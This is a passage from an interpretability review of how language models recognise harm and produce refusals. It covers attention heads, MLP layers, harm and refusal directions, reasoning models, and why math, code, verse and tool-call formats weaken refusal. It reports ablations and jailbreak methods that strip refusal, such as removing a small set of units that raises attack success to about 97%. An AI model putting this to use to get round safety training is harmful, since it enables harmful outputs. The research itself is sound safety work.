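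The other main explanation is that other parts of the model compensate, and Frank provides direct evidence for this. Phi-4-mini refused all 30 test requests both before and after he removed its gate. It refused 28 when he intervened on a group of heads in the same layer, and 18 when he intervened on 26 heads across several layers. In Gemma, even the broadest intervention ended only one refusal in 30. Compensation may also increase with model size. In all four pairs of models from the same generation, the strongest single head had a smaller effect in the larger model.

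Some of the compensation may come from MLP layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as the attention weights on every harmful benchmark. This agrees with the earlier finding that Llama 2 still refuses with pretrained attention matrices. Attention may still matter, because a head that safety training hardly changed may supply information that the MLP layers need. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that a small share of heads contributes strongly to the refusal signal and that late MLP layers also contribute.

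*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) searched for heads and neurons together instead of ranking heads alone. It attached a switch to every unit and used training to find a small set responsible for refusal. Removing this set, 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons, raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. This shows that refusal can collapse when parts that might compensate for each other are removed together. Because the set included both heads and neurons, the result doesn't show how much the heads contributed by themselves.

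The effect of disabling a head also depends on the method. If a head's output is zeroed, other components may compensate for the loss. Flattening its attention or subtracting the refusal direction makes the head produce a misleading output, which the rest of the model would have to counteract. This may be why changing one to eight heads had large effects in the Llama models, while zeroing 20 heads elsewhere had almost none. Huang and colleagues showed that zeroing can still work, but they chose heads by the refusal direction and zeroed as many as 200.

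The prompts also differ. A model usually refuses a plainly harmful request by a wide margin, so losing one head may weaken the refusal without ending it. Deng and colleagues zeroed heads on jailbreak prompts, where the model was already closer to answering, so weakening the refusal slightly could be enough to make it comply.

Together, the null results are good evidence that attention to the system prompt is a poor way to find the heads that matter and that refusal has backup mechanisms, but not that heads are irrelevant to refusal. Nobody appears to have compared the ranking methods and the ways of disabling heads on the same models and prompts, so it is unknown how much each explanation contributes to the null results.

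### Tests on mathematics and code

None of these studies appears to have tested its heads on harmful requests restated as mathematics or code. The jailbreak methods that Yin and colleagues list include neither format. Some of their plain requests asked for a program, but in ordinary sentences. Frank also tested the gate and its amplifiers with a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another but doesn't turn the request into an equation or a program.

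The SpecCloak study of engineering specifications measured what individual attention heads contribute to tokens typical of code, so it does not show whether the heads that support refusal became inactive.

The early heads might fail differently on a full restatement than they do in jailbreaks with added text. In those jailbreaks, the added text supplied a signal against refusal while the original request was still present. A full restatement has no separate added text, so the early heads might simply not detect anything harmful in the symbols. Their scores would then be close to those on harmless prompts, rather than pushed down by other tokens.

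Testing this would require harmless prompts in the same format as the harmful ones, because Yin and colleagues set each head's baseline with ordinary prose. Suppose a head scores 3 on harmful prose and 0 on harmless prose, but only 0.5 on a harmful request written as mathematics. If it scores −2.5 on harmless mathematics, the gap between harmful and harmless is still 3, and the format has only shifted the head's baseline.

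## Why can a model recognise harm and still not refuse?

A model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it, because the information about harm and the refusal signal are partly separate inside the model. Changing the request's format might weaken only the refusal signal and leave attention to the harmful content intact. Lost attention is therefore one of several possible explanations for why format affects refusal, and each predicts something different about the attention heads.

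### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues compared two tokens: the last token of the user's instruction and the last chat-template token after it. At each one, they averaged the residual stream over harmful instructions that the model refused ($\mu_H$) and over harmless instructions that it answered ($\mu_A$). A new instruction with the vector $h$ then gets the score

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_H) - \cos(h, \mu_A)$$

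A positive score means the instruction is closer to the refused harmful ones. A model that behaves correctly refuses exactly the harmful instructions, so the score could reflect either harm or refusal. The researchers therefore scored the models' mistakes.

| Mistake | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
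| Harmless, but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

On average, at the end of the instruction the vectors grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused. This held in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, although in Llama 2 the grouping at the template appeared only in later layers. The result fits the earlier finding that removing the template tokens weakens refusal. Without those tokens, the model still has information about harm but lacks the place where it usually forms a refusal.

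The difference between the averages at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the end of the template gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless instructions when the harmfulness direction was added and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

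Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues designed a reply inversion task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They added a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so it had to use a word of agreement to report harm. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is strong evidence that the two directions are not one signal at different strengths.

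Zhao and colleagues also trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of answers to harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores at the end of the instruction hardly changed.

The same scores show that separate encoding cannot explain every failure. Among attacks that had succeeded, a detector based on the harm score caught 91% to 100% of requests with text added after them, but only 42% to 75% of requests reworded to be persuasive. Rewording may therefore weaken harm recognition itself, which is relevant to formats that replace all of a request's words.

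### Limits of the separation

Information about harm is also present outside the instruction. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) predicted ten categories of harm from the last token of the prompt, with an AUC between 0.889 and 0.972. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B differ most in late layers. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, and it covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

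Producing harmful text may also be a separate ability. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed weights that a model uses to write harmful answers. The model was then much worse at writing them, even when the researchers bypassed refusal, and it began to refuse requests that only asked it to explain or detect harm.

A probe for harm may depend on the wording of its training prompts. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a probe scored harmful requests about the same whether the model answered them (0.975) or refused them (0.966), while harmless requests scored 0.055. But the probe detected only about half of the unsafe prompts that were phrased differently. A low score on a harmful request written as an equation could therefore mean either that the model missed the harm or that the probe does not work on equations.

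An online forum post raises a similar doubt, arguing that the refusal direction mostly tracks register (the grammatical style of a text) rather than danger. It compares commands and statements about harmful and neutral subjects in nine models, and reports that register had about eight times the effect of content.

The post is weak evidence about the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues because it derives its direction from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, whereas they compared harmful with harmless instructions, both largely requests. Some of the nine models also have no safety training, and the post doesn't test whether a change of register alters refusal. Its warning still matters when comparing formats, because turning a sentence into a program changes its register completely. Harmless programs are needed to measure how much of a change along the refusal direction comes from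 style.

### From attention to MLP layers

If harm and refusal are separate, some part of the model has to turn one into the other. Weng and colleagues traced this process in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each pair consisting of a pretrained model and its chat version. They measured how strongly a residual stream vector $h$ favours refusal as

$$E(h) = \ln \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \ln \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

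where $R$ is a set of refusing tokens, $C$ is a set of complying tokens, and $z_r(h)$ is the logit that token $r$ would get if the model made its prediction directly from $h$. The change in $E$ across an attention or MLP update is the refusal that the update writes. Suppose an MLP layer raises $E$ from 1 to 4 on harmful prompts and from −3 to −2 on harmless ones. It writes 3 and 1, so its harm-selective refusal writing is 2.

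Probes could detect harm more easily from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, however, the MLP layers wrote more harm-selective refusal than attention did. Chat training increased MLP writing in every pair but did not consistently make harm easier to detect. It also moved the writing towards the end of the network, where the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of positive MLP writing, up from 23%. This agrees with the finding that Llama 2 still refuses when given its pretrained version's attention matrices.

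Like direct logit attribution, this measure can miss an early head that brings in crucial information. The causal tests address this problem.

In one test, Weng and colleagues took attention updates from harmful prompts and inserted them into selected layers while the model processed harmless prompts, just before the answer. They then repeated the test with selected later MLP updates reset to their original values. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts the model refused with reasoning switched off.

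| Model | Unchanged | Attention from harmful prompts | Same, with later MLP updates reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, attention carried information that caused refusals, and most of its effect passed through MLP layers. Resetting the MLP updates removed 64% of the effect, as measured by $E$, in Llama, 65% in Qwen3 and 82% in Gemma.

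To check whether resetting any later component would have this result, the researchers also reset attention updates at the same depth. This removed at most 19% of the effect, and in two of three models it made the effect larger. The choice of MLP layers mattered less. In Gemma, resetting a random set of later MLP layers removed 74% of the effect, which suggests that many layers contribute to writing refusal.

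The reverse test more closely matches the idea of lost attention. When the researchers inserted attention updates from harmless prompts into harmful ones, Gemma answered 22 of 100 requests instead of 4, and Llama answered 10 instead of 8. Replacing the harm information that attention carries can end some refusals, but most remained. One reason may be that the intervention covered only some layers at a single position, so the information could have arrived by another route.

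The results in *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, seem to conflict with those of Weng and colleagues on the MLP layers. In Llama 2 7B, single MLP layers contributed relatively little to refusal, while one attention head in layer 21 contributed strongly. The results are compatible if many small MLP contributions add up, since Weng and colleagues sum over all layers. The two studies also used different models and different sets of words to measure refusal.

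### Two patterns of failure

Weng and colleagues combined their measurements into a recognition score from attention and a writing score from the MLP layers. Harmful requests that a model correctly refused scored high on both. Successful jailbreaks showed two patterns. With some methods, such as PAIR and AutoDAN, recognition remained fairly strong but the MLP layers wrote little refusal. With ReNeLLM, which disguises the request, both scores were low. It also had the highest attack success rate.

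He and colleagues found a similar division among seven attack methods. In Llama 2 7B, their probes classified prompts from ReNeLLM and from CodeChameleon, which presents requests in code, as safe in every layer. The probes classified prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN as safe in early layers but harmful by the final ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model may not recognise the harm in a request written as code.

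But the probes may have measured something else. He and colleagues applied them to the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly a refusal signal. The directions from two of the three kinds of probe also correspond to words such as "Sure" and "Sorry". A "safe" reading might therefore mean only that the model was about to answer. Weng and colleagues also measure recognition just before the answer, so a low score there does not rule out a strong harm signal at the request itself, like the one Chowdhury and colleagues found in role-play jailbreaks.

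The two scores contain different information. Weng and colleagues used them to decide whether each prompt should get a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. The average error rate across successful jailbreaks and two kinds of wrong refusal was 38.1% with the recognition score alone, 35.0% with the writing score alone and 30.3% with both.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model's chain of thought can determine whether it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* by generating five chains of thought for each of about 2,400 prompts and five answers from each chain. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began, answers from the same chain would vary as much as answers from different chains.

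Answers that followed the same chain of thought varied less than answers to the same prompt overall. In a Llama 8B model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.212 across all answers to a prompt to 0.108 within a chain. In GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003. Part of the drop is an artefact of sample size, because five answers miss rare outcomes more often than 25 do. But for some prompts, certain chains led to refusal every time while others always led to compliance, which is unlikely to be chance.

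For the prompts whose outcome depended most on the chain of thought, the researchers looked for the sentence in the chain that decided the outcome. In the imitation-trained Llama, it was often the first. With one opening sentence, the compliance score for a harmful request averaged 0.00 over 15 attempts, and with another of nearly the same meaning it averaged 0.98. In GPT-OSS, the outcome was decided more gradually. The two models differ in size as well as training, so training alone may not explain the contrast.

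Removing the refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30% of their original value.

Harm recognition and refusal also follow different timelines in these models. Weng and colleagues could detect a harm signal throughout the reasoning of six Qwen models, though less clearly in the middle. The MLP layers added little to the refusal signal during the reasoning, then a great deal just before the answer. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that some reasoning models maintain a refusal signal until the last few tokens and then lose it. When they cut the reasoning short, the signal dropped less and the models refused more often.

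Reasoning could reduce the effect of a request's format, because a model might restate an equation or program in plain words before it answers, giving its attention heads familiar words to process. But the model could also restate the request as a neutral task, and the sensitivity to opening sentences suggests that the choice of restatement may determine whether it refuses.

### Four explanations of format effects

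The best-supported explanation differs by format. Missing trigger words probably matter most for verse, while having a competing task probably matters most for code. The evidence for mathematics does not clearly favour any one explanation. The table lists what each explanation predicts when a change of format makes a model stop refusing.

| Explanation | Attention | Harm signal | Typical answer |
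|---|---|---|---|
| Missing trigger words | Heads that respond to alarming words have little to attend to | Weak | Relevant and harmful |
| Format absent from safety training | Still brings in information about harm | Strong, but MLP layers write little refusal | Relevant and harmful |
| Competing task | Shifts towards words that specify the output | Strong, but the push towards the task is stronger | Carries out the task, such as a program |
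| Failure to understand | Much the same as for harmless prompts in that format | Weak or absent | Vague, wrong or off topic |

These explanations can also apply together. Restating a harmful request entirely in mathematics may remove alarming words, make the request look unlike any training example and turn it into a request for a proof.

### Missing trigger words

Models react to particular wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of the arithmetic problems with alarming stories, and in the verse study, explicit vocabulary was the only single change that consistently affected safety. If surface notation left the alarming words in place, this sensitivity could also explain why full mathematical restatement made attacks more successful but surface notation did not.

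*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that triggers include more than alarming words. The researchers removed the harmful parts of harmful training requests, and a safety-trained model still refused many of the harmless phrases that remained. It refused less often as the researchers reworded these phrases to be less like the original requests. Refusal here depended on similarity to the training examples, so there is no sharp line between a missing trigger and an unfamiliar format.

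The engineering specifications are the clearest evidence that vocabulary alone doesn't explain refusal. The models refused most of the plain requests but very few of the specifications, even though the specifications kept the explicit risk words. If the attention heads that detect those words were still attending to them, something later in the model must have prevented refusal.

### Formats absent from safety training

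One explanation is mismatched generalisation, a term Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023. If safety training mainly teaches MLP layers to write refusals, a model could recognise harm in an unfamiliar format but not have learned to connect it with refusal. This is plausible because Weng and colleagues found that chat training strengthened refusal writing without consistently improving recognition of harm.

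The closest measurements compare human languages, not mathematics or code. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model that detects harm in English and several Indian languages but refuses unevenly across them. A probe identified the language with 99.6% accuracy in the first layer, 40% in layer 11 and 96% in layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers therefore largely remove information about the language and represent harm in a shared form. The change that produces refusal comes later and is nearly unrelated to the direction that represents harm, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10.

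A language differs from an equation, however, and even this model recognised harm more strongly in English. If unfamiliarity alone explained the failures to refuse, surface mathematical notation should also weaken refusal, but it did not make attacks more successful. The explanation is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders rarely know which formats the safety training included. Researchers could instead add refusals in one new format to an open model's training. If the model then refused harmful requests in that format while its attention to the harmful content stayed the same, lost attention would be an unlikely cause of the earlier failures.

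### A competing task

A request for a program or a function call gives the model a specific form of output to produce, which may compete with refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests for actions that software tools could carry out. It kept the text of each request the same and changed only the surrounding instructions and the available tools. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

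| Model | Ordinary conversation | Tools available, reply in words | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Missing trigger words cannot explain these drops in refusal, because the wording of the requests stayed the same. The models probably understood the requests, since they refused nearly all of them in conversation. Information about harm also remained easy to read inside the models. When this harm signal was equally strong, the models were less likely to refuse if they had to call a tool, as if the threshold for refusal had risen.

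The shift towards code output in the specification study suggests the same thing. But models still refused most plain requests for programs, so asking for code is not enough by itself to prevent refusal. The tool experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of a competing task from that of an unfamiliar format, because safety training may contain few prompts that describe tools. Refusal had already fallen when tools were available but the model only had to reply in words. A judge model scored the conversations, while the other conditions were scored by checking for actual tool calls, so small differences between the columns may not be meaningful.

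Rodríguez and colleagues did not measure attention weights. If a competing task draws attention to the required output, the harmful words must receive a smaller share of attention unless other tokens lose weight instead. The attention rate would then look the same as when lost attention causes the failure to refuse, even though the model still recognises the harm. Comparing requests that differ only in the output they ask for, with and without a harmful goal, would help separate the two explanations.

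### Failure to understand

A model that can't work out what a request means has no reason to refuse it, but it usually can't give useful help either. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified 99.2% of goals written in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four languages with less training data. Of 200 harmless answers checked from the Chinese and Hindi tests, 40.0% were real refusals, while 51.5% avoided the required language or weren't proper answers. In larger models, most of the harmless answers in every language were refusals.

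A model that misunderstands a request therefore refuses less often, but it doesn't give harmful answers more often by the same amount. Full mathematical restatements did raise the attack success rate, which is evidence against complete misunderstanding as the main cause. However, a lenient judge could have counted some answers as successful attacks when they only appeared relevant.

Partial misunderstanding is harder to rule out. A model might follow every step of a calculation without connecting the symbols to a real harmful purpose. It could then answer correctly with almost no harm signal, and it would pass a test on harmless problems in the same notation. Asking the model whether the prompt could cause harm, as in the reply inversion task, would be a better check. If it says that a mathematical prompt could cause harm but answers the same prompt when the question is absent, it can recognise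 harm in that format. If it replies "No", it may have failed to recognise the harm, and attention could be part of the cause.
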